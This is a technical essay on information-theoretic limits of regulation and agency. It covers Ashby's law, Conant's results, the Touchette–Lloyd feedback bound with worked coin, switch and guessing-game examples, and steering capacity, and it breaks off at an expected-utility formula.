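# Information bounds on the coupling between an agent and its environment, and the informational cost of agency

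## The question, and the information theory it needs

Information bounds on control are theorems about regulators. A regulator is anything whose actions keep some quantity steady while the surroundings disturb it, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, or the part of an animal's brain that keeps its blood temperature constant. To counter a disturbance, a regulator has to vary its actions with it, and the theorems quantify how closely in bits, the unit of information in Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, derived an early bound of this kind in 1956, and physicists and control engineers have sharpened it since. Two preprints from 2026 make a much broader claim, that agency itself, in the sense of action that depends on observation, has an "informational cost".

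Whether that claim follows from the older theorems depends on what quantity each theorem measures and which system, if any, must expend resources to provide it. It also matters whether the bounds apply only to agents or also to thermostats.

In the smallest case, somebody tosses a fair coin and sets a switch to 0 or 1 accordingly. A regulator can then leave the switch alone or flip it, and its task is to make the switch end in the same position every time. If the regulator can't see the switch, the final position is as random as the coin, whether it always leaves the switch alone, always flips it, or flips it at random. If it can see the switch, it can flip it only when it shows 1, so that the switch always ends at 0. Cancelling one unknown bit therefore takes one bit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means only that the action depends statistically on the switch. Now suppose the regulator's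 sensor misreads the switch one time in ten. The switch then ends in the wrong position one time in ten, so the regulator has some knowledge, but less than one bit. We need information theory to calculate how much less.

### The measures

The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely numbers has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. Flipping a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because the guess "heads" is usually right.

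Conditional entropy, H(X|A), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If X is a whole number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely, and A is whether X is even, then learning A leaves four possibilities, so the conditional entropy is 2 bits. Entropy and conditional entropy obey a chain rule, H(X,A) = H(A) + H(X|A), which in this example gives 3 = 1 + 2 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

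I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Before the faulty sensor gives a reading, the position of the switch is uncertain by 1 bit. After the reading, there is a 0.9 probability that the switch is where the sensor shows it, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The sensor therefore supplies 0.531 bits, just over half of what a perfect sensor would, although it is right nine times in ten. Tishby and Polani explain in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* that mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, a limit used later for Ashby's law.

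These results concern averages. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that learning one variable does not, on average, make the other harder to predict. A single reading can still increase the uncertainty. Suppose the switch shows 1 only one time in ten, and the sensor is still wrong one time in ten. Before any reading, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits. A reading of 1 is equally likely to be right or wrong, so it raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. Readings of 0 are much more common and leave little uncertainty, so the average falls to 0.258 bits.

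The last measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow p with a code built for q. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the code assumes a fair coin, the waste is 0.531 bits per toss. The reverse mistake wastes 0.737 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when p and q agree, and infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence between the joint distribution of X and A and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The mutual information between the faulty sensor and the switch is also 0.531 bits, because each reading takes the odds on the switch from even to nine to one.

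The data-processing inequality connects these measures to regulators. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) states that if Z is a function of Y, possibly a random one, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). An action that a regulator computes from a sensor reading therefore carries no more information about the world than the reading did.

### Blind and sighted policies

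The general set-up has three variables. X is the state of the environment before the action, A is the action, and Y is the state afterwards. The policy is the rule P(A|X) by which the action depends on the state. The dynamics, P(Y|X,A), fix how the state and the action together produce the result, and they may be noisy. The probability of a whole episode is the product

P(x,a,y) = P(x) P(a|x) P(y|x,a)

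and only the middle factor belongs to the regulator. In the switch example, X is the coin, A is "flip" or "leave", and Y is the final position. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, use the same one-bit system as their running example, under the name of a controlled-NOT gate. They merge the sensor and the actuator into a single controller, as the notation here does.

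Under a blind policy, the action is independent of the state, so P(a|x) = P(a) and I(X;A) = 0. Control engineers call this open-loop control, and Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples. The action can still vary, for instance if the regulator chooses it by tossing its own coin. A sighted policy has I(X;A) > 0, and engineers call it closed-loop or feedback control.

A sighted policy does not necessarily regulate well. Suppose the environment consists of two coins, only one of which sets the switch, and the regulator's action copies the other. The action then carries one bit about the environment but does nothing for the result. A blind policy can also succeed. If the switch sits on a spring that returns it to 0 whatever anyone does, a blind policy achieves perfect constancy, but only because of the spring. Any theorem that infers information from success has to account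 for cases like this, where the regulator did not cause the success.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, dealt with it by an assumption. He described regulation as a game played on a table. An opponent picks a row, which is the disturbance. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, which is its response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby considered tables in which no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so if the regulator's move is fixed, different disturbances give different outcomes, and the environment never cancels a disturbance by itself. A regulator that wants a constant result must then change its move whenever the disturbance changes. Once it runs out of new moves, it has to accept a new outcome. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes will occur.

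The version in entropies takes three lines, with X as the disturbance, A as the regulator's move and Y as the outcome:

1. H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), because learning the move cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome.
2. H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A), because for a given move the outcome identifies the disturbance, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(A), by the definition of mutual information and the fact that it cannot exceed H(A).

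Together they give the law:

H(Y) ≥ H(X) − I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(A)

Ashby's book contains the middle term as well as the right-hand version, which is the one people usually remember. In that version the regulator's variety has to match the variety of the disturbances, hence Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". In the letters used here, his final line is H(Y) ≥ H(X) + H(A|X) − H(A), and H(A) − H(A|X) is the mutual information. He added that this lower bound is smallest when the response is a determinate function of the disturbance, since H(A|X) is then zero.

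The middle term is the one that matters for agency, and a small table shows why. The table has four equally likely disturbances, so H(X) = 2 bits, and the regulator has two moves.

| Disturbance | Outcome under move 1 | Outcome under move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

No outcome repeats within a column, so the law applies. Five policies fare as follows, in bits.

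| Policy | H(A) | I(X;A) | Floor, H(X) − I(X;A) | H(Y) achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin for the move | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Move 1 against 1 and 3, move 2 against 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but with the wrong move one time in ten | 1 | 0.531 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
| Move 1 against 1 and 2, move 2 against 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The coin-tosser has as much variety as the good regulator but gains no benefit from it, which the right-hand version of the law does not show. The last policy carries a full bit of information about the disturbance, but this doesn't help because its four outcomes are all different. Information about the disturbance is necessary but not sufficient for doing better than the blind policies on this table.

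Some tables also have a floor that no policy can reach. One of Ashby's tables has nine disturbances and three responses, so the law sets the floor at three outcomes. Working through the cells shows that every policy produces at least five, because two rows contain only outcomes that no other row shares.

The law also lets an observer infer how much information a regulator uses without examining its internals. If the observed outcomes have entropy H(Y) and the assumption about the columns holds, the regulator's moves must carry at least H(X) − H(Y) bits about the disturbance. This kind of inference is the main reason these bounds are of interest in the study of agents.

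Ashby wrote that his law "owes nothing to experiment", since it is a statement about how one can arrange the entries of a table. No device can break it, but we can't apply it to a real system until someone has drawn up the table. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) identifies the way of counting disturbances as the key assumption in any real application. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) gives a rule for counting: two states of the environment that require the same behaviour should count as one. Ashby's camera example follows this rule, because a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance needs at least twenty settings. His remark that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power" is much shakier, because nobody has listed which differences among Germans called for different orders.

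Ashby also relaxed the assumption about the columns. If fixing the regulator's move removes up to K bits of the disturbance's variety, the lower bound drops by K. In the example of the spring on the switch, K equals H(X). Touchette and Lloyd's bound handles the same difficulty more generally by comparing a policy that uses observations with the best blind policy.

He then restated the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. He matched this to Shannon's tenth theorem, which limits the noise that a correction channel can remove from a message to the information the channel can carry. In Ashby's version, the disturbance is the noise and the message to restore is a constant. In one of his exercises, a ship's telegraph can send one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can take one of fifty positions every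 second. Together, these controls can carry about 6.3 bits per second. If they normally suffice for full regulation, then the disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals normally don't exceed that rate.

### What Conant added

In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before choosing its move, but many regulators see only the disturbance's effects. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, tied regulation to the mutual information between the regulator and its opponent and distinguished two types of regulator. A cause-controlled regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance and is limited by its channel capacity. An error-controlled regulator, such as an ordinary thermostat, learns of the disturbance only through its effect on the outcome. Conant showed that error-controlled regulators are essentially coding devices that exploit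 constraints in the sequence of disturbances.

In the switch example, suppose someone tosses a fresh coin every day and the regulator sees only where the switch ended up on previous days. Those results don't help predict today's toss, so the full bit of uncertainty remains in the outcome. Now suppose the coin keeps its position from one day to the next nine times in ten. The regulator can work out yesterday's position from yesterday's result and its own move, and that position predicts today's with 90 per cent accuracy. This gives the regulator 0.531 bits of information about today's position and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty in the outcome.

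In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, which goes on to prove the "good regulator theorem", Conant and Ashby (1970) report Conant's result that error control cannot bring the entropy of the outcome to zero, while cause control can in principle. An error-controlled regulator gets information about the disturbance only from the outcome, and a perfectly constant outcome would carry none, so some error has to remain. They give the example of a cow, whose brain contains an error-controlled centre that generates heat when the blood cools. But if a stream of ice-cold air hits the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its nervous system has already sensed the cold at the skin.

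Conant and Ashby call error control primitive and inferior, which seems too harsh as engineering advice. A thermostat responds to an open window or a crowded room without a sensor for either, whereas a cause-controlled regulator needs a channel for every disturbance it must handle.

### Three meanings of "cost"

So far, the "cost" of regulation has meant information that must be present. Tishby and Polani use the word this way when they write about the informational cost of handling a task. This cost is a requirement on the joint distribution of X and A, and meeting it need not use anything up. For example, after one regulator has read the switch's position, a second could still read it.

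The three-line derivation above doesn't involve heat or temperature, so getting from bits to joules requires a further premise about the physics of the regulator. Physicists have, however, linked information to entropy reduction since James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts the molecules of a gas by observing them, and Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge the demon as a forerunner. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) even describes Ashby's law as essentially a formulation of the second law of thermodynamics.

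The 2026 preprints mean something else again, namely predictability that is lost. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines a quantity called bi-predictability,

P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

where S, A and S′ are the observation, the action and the outcome, corresponding to X, A and Y. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) argues that when actions depend on observations, that dependency takes up part of the available uncertainty before any outcome occurs, and leaves a smaller fraction for shared predictability. The switch already shows how far this is from Ashby's count. A regulator that never moves leaves the outcome equal to the coin, so P = 1/(1 + 0 + 1), or one half, which is the highest value P can take. The regulator that cancels the coin perfectly leaves a constant outcome with nothing in it to predict, and its P is zero.

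## The Touchette–Lloyd bound on feedback control

Ashby's law holds on tables where a fixed move never cancels a disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd proved a bound that also covers environments that cancel some disturbances by themselves, as the spring on the switch does. It compares the regulator with one that can't see the state, and limits the difference by the information in the regulator's actions:

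ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the entropy reduction that a policy achieves from a given starting distribution, and I(X;A) is the mutual information between state and action under that policy. The blind baseline B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve in the same environment, over all starting distributions. If a regulator reduces entropy by two bits more than B, its actions must carry at least two bits of information about the state.

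Touchette's master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), uses the example of a signalman, adapted from Norbert Wiener, to explain why some tasks need no information. Trains arrive on two tracks, and the signalman has to set a junction to match the track, or the train crashes. If both tracks are equally likely, he needs one bit of information per train. Touchette then replaces the junction with one where the two tracks merge. Every train now ends up on the same outgoing line whatever the signalman does, so the entropy still falls by one bit, but he needs no information. The baseline is zero for the first junction and one bit for the second. An observer who sees only that the trains all leave on one line can't conclude that anybody is watching the tracks without also knowing how the junction works.

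### Where the theorem came from

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a letter published in 2000, described feedback control as essentially "a zero sum game": each bit of information buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what control without information can achieve. Their proof starts from an identity that they credit to a 1989 paper by Lloyd in *Physical Review A*. The identity treats the environment, the regulator and everything else that affects them as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Let R be everything in that system apart from the state of the environment, and R′ the same things after the action. The total entropy is H(X) + H(R) − I(X;R) before the action and H(Y) + H(R′) − I(Y;R′) afterwards. Setting the two equal gives

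ΔH = [H(R′) − H(R)] − I(Y;R′) + I(X;R)

So the environment can lose entropy in two ways: the rest of the system gains some, or the regulator uses up an initial correlation. Under a blind policy there is no such correlation, so I(X;R) = 0. Touchette and Lloyd therefore took the maximum of the other terms as the blind baseline and added I(X;R), which equals I(X;A) in their construction.

This last step has a gap, because a sighted policy can make those other terms larger than any blind policy could from the same starting distribution, and the letter doesn't specify which starting distributions the baseline covers. Touchette's thesis, from the same year, states that the baseline covers all of them and gives a different proof that shows why it must. The 2004 paper repeats that proof and states the bound as Theorem 10.

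The theorem covers a single step of control. For continuous control, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) showed in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that information must flow at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the control stopped.

### The proof

The later proof needs only the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

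1. Pick an action a, and consider only the episodes in which the regulator takes it. In those episodes the state follows the distribution P(x|a), which equals P(a|x)P(x)/P(a) by Bayes' rule. The outcome then follows P(y|a) = Σ P(y|x,a) P(x|a), summed over x.
2. Now imagine a blind policy that always takes action a, in an environment whose starting distribution happens to be P(x|a). Its outcomes follow exactly the same distribution. Since the baseline covers every blind policy and every starting distribution, it covers this case: H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.
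3. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
4. Learning the action can't raise the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Together with step 3, this gives H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(X), and using H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A), gives ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A).

The main idea, in the second step, is that once a sighted regulator has chosen its action, it is in the same position as a blind regulator facing a narrower range of states. The information narrows that range by I(X;A) bits on average, and what happens next depends only on the dynamics, which may be noisy.

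The theorem concerns H(Y), the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know what the regulator did. Touchette argues that using H(Y|A), the uncertainty for someone who does know, would confuse control with measurement. Reading a thermometer lowers the reader's uncertainty about a room's temperature without changing the temperature. A controller has to act on the system so that the uncertainty falls for every observer.

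Touchette and Lloyd prove that, for a blind policy and any starting distribution, some fixed action does at least as well as any random choice among actions. If the action is random, then H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). H(Y|A) is the average of the entropies that the individual actions leave, so it can't be lower than the entropy left by the best one. B is therefore easier to calculate than its definition suggests, because only fixed actions need to be checked for each starting distribution. When every fixed action just relabels the states, as in Ashby's tables, B is zero and the theorem reduces to Ashby's law.

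### One bit for one bit

The switch from the previous section is the simplest case. Action 0 leaves the switch alone and action 1 flips it, so Y = X xor A. Neither action on its own changes the entropy, so B = 0 and the theorem becomes ΔH ≤ I(X;A).

If X is a fair coin, a regulator with a perfect sensor uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, which meets the bound exactly. A regulator with the sensor that errs one time in ten also meets it exactly. The switch ends at 1 only when the sensor is wrong, so the entropy falls by 0.531 bits, which is the information the sensor supplies. A sensor that is always wrong removes as much entropy as a perfect one, because the switch then always ends at 1, and a constant result has zero entropy whatever its value.

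Suppose the regulator repeats the procedure with the faulty sensor. After the first round, the switch shows 1 one time in ten. The second reading has an independent error and carries 0.211 bits about the position. But if the regulator follows the same rule, the final position again depends only on the sensor's error, so the switch still shows 1 one time in ten and the extra information brings no improvement. Touchette points out that a second application of the control never helps in this example, whatever the sensor's error rate.

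Changing the rule doesn't help here either. The regulator could flip the switch on a reading of 1, on a reading of 0, always, or never, and all four rules leave the switch in its rarer position one time in ten. If the second sensor instead errs one time in five, flipping on a reading of 1 raises the entropy from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, even though the reading carries 0.105 bits of information. The theorem limits how much information can help, but it allows for information that doesn't help at all.

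A faulty actuator, unlike a faulty sensor, doesn't reduce the information the action carries about the state. Suppose the sensor is perfect and the coin fair, but the mechanism that moves the switch does the opposite of what it should one time in ten. The switch again ends in the wrong position one time in ten, so the entropy reduction is 0.531 bits, but the action carries a full bit about the state. Someone who sees only the starting and final entropies can't distinguish the two faults, and in both cases can infer only that the action carried at least 0.531 bits.

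### The five-bit guessing game

In the next example, the bound is much looser. A computer draws a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, so H(X) = 5 bits. A player then enters a string. If it matches the computer's string, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

To find the baseline, suppose she always enters 11111. The draws 11111 and 00000 now lead to the same output, and all other draws come out unchanged. This loses only the information about which of those two strings the computer drew, which is at most one bit, and exactly one bit if the computer draws only from those two with equal probability. The same is true of any other fixed entry except 00000, which changes nothing. So B = 1 bit, although a blind player facing all 32 strings removes only 0.06 bits, since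 the two merged strings rarely come up.

Now suppose the player sees the first four digits and enters them followed by a 1. She is right half the time. The output is 00000 with probability 17/32, because sixteen of the 32 possible strings lead to a correct guess and one more is 00000 itself. Each of the other fifteen strings that end in 0 has probability 1/32. This gives H(Y) = 2.83 bits, an entropy reduction of 2.17 bits. After subtracting the baseline, an observer can infer that her entries carry at least 1.17 bits of information, compared with the 4 bits they do carry.

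Part of the difference comes from step 4 of the proof, which replaces H(Y|A) with H(Y). The difference between those two is I(Y;A), the information that the outcome carries about the action. In this game it is large, because the output often gives away what she entered. If the output is 10110, for example, she must have entered 10111. Stopping the proof at step 3 avoids this loss. Substituting H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A) and H(Y|A) = H(Y) − I(Y;A) gives a sharper form of the theorem:

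I(X;A) ≥ ΔH − B + I(Y;A)

For any given entry, the computer could have drawn only two strings. In fifteen cases out of sixteen, these lead to different outputs, so one bit of uncertainty remains. In the sixteenth, she enters 00001, both draws lead to 00000, and none remains. H(Y|A) is therefore 15/16, or 0.94 bits, and I(Y;A) is 2.83 − 0.94 = 1.89 bits. Adding this to 1.17 gives a lower bound of 3.06 bits.

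The remaining 0.94 bits of slack come from step 2. The baseline allows for every entry to remove a full bit, but only one entry in sixteen does.

The same calculation works for players who see fewer digits, or all five, and enter ones for any digits they don't see. All figures are in bits.

| Digits seen, equal to I(X;A) | H(Y) | ΔH | Lower bound on I(X;A) from the theorem | Lower bound from the sharper form |
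|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A player who sees three of the five digits may still not do well enough for the original theorem to give a nontrivial bound. Even for a player who sees all five digits and wins every time, its bound is one bit too low. The sharper form does much better between these two cases, but it requires a record of the player's entries as well as the outputs, while the original requires only the rules of the game and the two entropies. If an observer can match each entry to the string the computer drew, neither form is needed, because I(X;A) can be calculated directly from the record.

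Changing the starting distribution can also give a better bound. Suppose the computer draws only from the sixteen strings that end in 1, so that H(X) = 4 bits. The player who sees four digits and adds a 1 is now always right, so the output is always 00000 and the entropy reduction is 4 bits. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 3 bits without any record of her entries. Her policy is the same as before, and her entries still carry 4 bits. An experimenter who can choose the starting distribution should therefore look for one on which the policy does especially well. The bound applies to the information used under that distribution, though, and the same policy may use less under another.

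### When the bound is exact

Touchette and Lloyd call a sighted policy optimal if every bit of its information yields a full bit of entropy reduction beyond what blind control achieves. Their Theorem 11 gives a condition for optimality when the amount of entropy removed is the same for every action and does not differ between blind and sighted control. In that case, the policy is optimal exactly when the outcome is independent of the action. If the outcome still depends on the action, the mutual information between them is part of the remaining entropy.

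One of their examples shows how a regulator can waste information by reacting too strongly. The regulator measures a numerical state with some error, then subtracts a correction to bring the state towards zero. Suppose the state follows a normal distribution with variance 3 and the measurement error has variance 1. The measurement then carries ½ log₂(1 + 3/1) = 1 bit of information. Subtracting a fixed number shifts the distribution without changing its entropy, so the baseline is zero.

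A regulator that subtracts the whole measurement removes the original state but leaves the measurement error, which has variance 1. For normal distributions, the entropy reduction is half the logarithm of the ratio of the initial variance to the final one, here ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. A regulator that subtracts only three quarters of the measurement lowers the variance to 0.75, which gives a reduction of ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. In general, Touchette and Lloyd find that the best fraction to subtract is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the state and N that of the error. Both regulators get the same information from the same sensor, so the first one loses 0.21 bits entirely because of its control rule.

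### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The theorem would be false if its baseline were the best blind policy from the same starting distribution as the sighted policy. That comparison might seem fairer, because the blind player in the guessing game removes only 0.06 bits when all 32 strings are equally likely, which makes a baseline of one bit look too generous.

A harsher version of the game provides a counterexample. A correct guess still gives 00000, but a wrong guess gives one of the other 31 strings, chosen at random. Suppose a blind player always enters the same string, and the computer draws that string with probability p. The output is then 00000 with probability p, and the other 31 strings are equally likely. This is the highest-entropy distribution that gives one of the 32 strings probability p. The computer's distribution also gives one string probability p, so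 H(X) is never larger than H(Y). A blind player can at best leave the entropy unchanged, for instance when the computer always draws the string she enters, so the baseline is 0.

The computer again draws from the sixteen strings that end in 1. The player who sees the first four digits always guesses correctly, using 4 bits of information to remove all 4 bits of entropy. With a baseline of 0, the theorem holds with equality.

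A blind player facing the same sixteen strings can't avoid increasing the entropy. Her best option is to enter a string that ends in 0, which is certain to miss. The output is then equally likely to be any of 31 strings, so its entropy is 4.95 bits, an increase of 0.95. If this were the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted player to reducing the entropy by −0.95 + 4 = 3.05 bits, but she reduces it by 4.

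The discrepancy is larger with only two equally likely strings. A player who knows which one the computer drew has one bit of information and leaves no entropy. The best blind player picks one of the two and leaves 3.48 bits of entropy, so one bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits. The limit of one bit of entropy reduction per bit of information holds only relative to a baseline that covers all starting distributions, and does not limit how much information can help in a particular situation.

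Touchette ran into the same problem with a particle in a box, which his thesis discusses as a possible counterexample. The particle is equally likely to be in any of N positions, and the controller has two actions. One moves a particle from the left half of the box to the leftmost position, but lets a particle from the right half spread over the whole box. The other does the reverse.

In a box with 32 positions, a controller that measures which half the particle is in gets one bit of information. It always squeezes the correct half, so the particle ends up at one end or the other, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 1. A controller without this information, starting from the same entropy, removes only 1.60 bits. Adding the one bit of information gives 2.60 bits, less than the 4 bits that the first controller removes. Touchette found this apparent violation of the bound for any box with more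 than six positions.

The violation disappears once the baseline includes a particle that starts somewhere in the left half. A blind controller that always squeezes the left half then removes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This raises the sighted controller's limit to 5 bits, above its actual reduction of 4 bits. The baseline must include this case because of step 2 of the proof, which compares a controller that knows the particle's half with a blind controller acting on a particle that starts in that half.

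Touchette noted that a narrower baseline is enough if the policy is known. The baseline then needs to cover only the actual starting distribution and the distributions P(x|a) that remain after each action, and the proof uses only the P(x|a). In the harsher guessing game, this can close the gap between the lower bound and the true value. With all 32 strings equally likely, the player who sees four digits reduces the entropy by 1.52 bits, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 1.52 bits. The sharper form doesn't improve on this, because the output is independent of her entry. But each entry leaves two equally likely draws, and even the best blind player increases the entropy by 2.48 bits when starting from two equally likely strings. With −2.48 as the baseline, the lower bound becomes 4 bits, the true value.

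Anyone who knows the distributions P(x|a) and how often the player takes each action can calculate I(X;A) without the theorem. The full baseline gives a weaker result, but it depends only on the dynamics, so an observer can calculate it before knowing anything about the regulator.

For the same reason, the theorem can understate the information a regulator uses. If the switch also has a reset button that sets it to 0 from either position, a blind policy can press the button every time, so the baseline rises from 0 to 1 bit. A regulator that ignores the button and cancels the coin with its sensor still uses one bit, but the lower bound is now zero.

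A positive lower bound also does not show how the information reached the regulator. Touchette gives the example of a controller that never measures the current state but calculates it from past states and the known dynamics. Its actions depend statistically on the state, so its policy counts as sighted, just as it would if the controller had a sensor.

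## How the bound changes with the measure of success

The Touchette–Lloyd bound measures success by entropy, so a switch that always ends at 1 counts as much as one that always ends at 0. Most regulators are meant to reach particular states. A thermostat that held a room at a constant 40 degrees would achieve very low entropy but be useless. With entropy as the measure, one bit of information gives at most one bit of control, but this limit does not hold for several other natural measures of success.

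### Steering capacity

John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. By optimization he meant the ability to steer the outcome towards whatever goal one happens to have. To measure it, suppose that someone hands the regulator a random goal G, which is independent of the state X. The regulator chooses its action A in the light of G and of whatever it can see of X, and the environment then produces the outcome Y. The steering capacity is the largest mutual information between goal and outcome that any policy can achieve:

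C = max I(G;Y)

An observer who sees only the outcomes can then learn up to C bits about the regulator's goal. A regulator that produces the same outcome whatever its goal has a steering capacity of zero, even though its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy.

The definition is Shannon's channel capacity, except that the sender, but not the receiver, can see some of the noise in advance. The goal is the message, the action is the signal, the state is the noise, and the outcome is the received signal. Wentworth conjectured that seeing n bits of the noise raises the capacity by at most n bits.

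The switch fits the conjecture. A regulator that can't see the switch can't influence where it ends, so its capacity is zero. One bit of observation lets the regulator make the switch end at 0 or at 1, as its goal requires, which raises its capacity to one bit.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from other people's attempts. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The regulator's action is a guess at the password and a message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise it is 0. A regulator that doesn't know the password guesses right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A regulator that knows the password gets a million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add almost a million bits of steering.

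In a less extreme example, a single bit of observation roughly doubles the capacity. The action is a whole number written with 1,000 binary digits, and the state is the toss of a fair coin. If the coin shows heads, only even numbers get through, and if it shows tails, only odd ones do. Blocked numbers come out as 0. A regulator that sees the coin can use the first 999 digits for its goal and set the last digit to match the coin, so its capacity is about 999 bits. A regulator that can't see the coin loses half of its messages, so its capacity is about 500 bits.

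Doubling is also close to the most that one bit can do. Suppose the observation consists of n random bits, all combinations equally likely, and C is the capacity of a regulator that sees them. For at least one value of the observation, the outcome must carry at least C bits about the goal whenever that value occurs, since otherwise the overall figure would be lower. A blind regulator can act as though that value always occurred. It will be right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in those cases it steers as well as the sighted regulator. The receiver doesn't know which cases those are, but that uncertainty costs at most h(2⁻ⁿ) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Rearranging gives a limit on what the observation can achieve:

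C ≤ 2ⁿ × [C_blind + h(2⁻ⁿ)]

All three examples come close to this limit or at least respect it.

| Example | Bits observed | Blind capacity | Sighted capacity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Odd and even numbers | 1 | about 500 | about 999 | about 1,002 |
| Password | 50 | about 0.0000000009 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,051 |

Each additional bit of observation can double the capacity, apart from a small extra term, whereas under the conjecture it could add at most one bit.

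### Who built the lock?

The natural reply is that locks are unusual, and that somebody had to do a lot of optimization to make one. A button could be wired to open a thousand doors when someone presses it and close them all otherwise. The person at the button only chooses between two arrangements of the doors, and whoever did the wiring settled the rest. The button's steering capacity is therefore one bit, which is correct, even though each arrangement is so specific that it might look like a thousand bits of control.

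The password is harder to dismiss in this way, since its holder really can choose among all the possible messages. A little knowledge can also have a large effect where there is no lock. Anyone who knows which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, can produce fertilizer on an enormous scale. One can answer that this is knowledge of the laws of nature rather than of the present state of the world, and that the chemist must also know what is in each tank. That seems right, but it means that the amount of steering depends on how the world is already arranged and can't be determined by counting observed bits.

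The counterexample doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. To see why, replace the channel with a register of a million random bits, all of which go to 0 when someone enters the right password. A regulator that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy while using 50 bits of information. A blind regulator facing a random password removes practically none. However, the baseline of Touchette and Lloyd covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is certain. A blind regulator that always enters that password clears the register too, so the baseline is a million bits, and the theorem becomes

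1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50

This is true but gives no information about the regulator. Someone who watched the regulator clear the register every day, with a new password each time, could infer nothing from the theorem about whether it knew the passwords. The narrower baseline from Touchette's thesis doesn't help, because it also includes the cases that remain once the regulator has entered the right password, and in those cases the password is certain.

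The theorem becomes more restrictive again if the entropy is measured over everything the lock affects. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so a real device can't erase a million random bits and has to move them somewhere. If the lock swaps the contents of the register with a reserve of a million zeros, the register becomes blank but the reserve becomes random, and their combined entropy is unchanged. A fixed reversible action only relabels the states of the whole system, so it can't reduce the total entropy. The baseline is therefore zero, and one bit of information again removes at most one bit of entropy.

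On this accounting, the 50 bits gave access to order that someone had stored in the reserve beforehand, rather than creating the order in the register. This is a more exact version of the reply that somebody had to build the lock. It doesn't rescue Wentworth's conjecture, though, because people usually care about the register, not the reserve, and the person with the password still controls the register.

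### Expected utility

A more common measure of success is expected utility. A utility function assigns a number u(y) to every outcome according to how good it is, and a good policy is one that makes the average of that number high. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, lists as an open question whether a policy that achieves a given expected utility must have some minimum of mutual information with the state. The most direct analogue of the theorem would be

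E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)] ≤ B_u + I(X;A)

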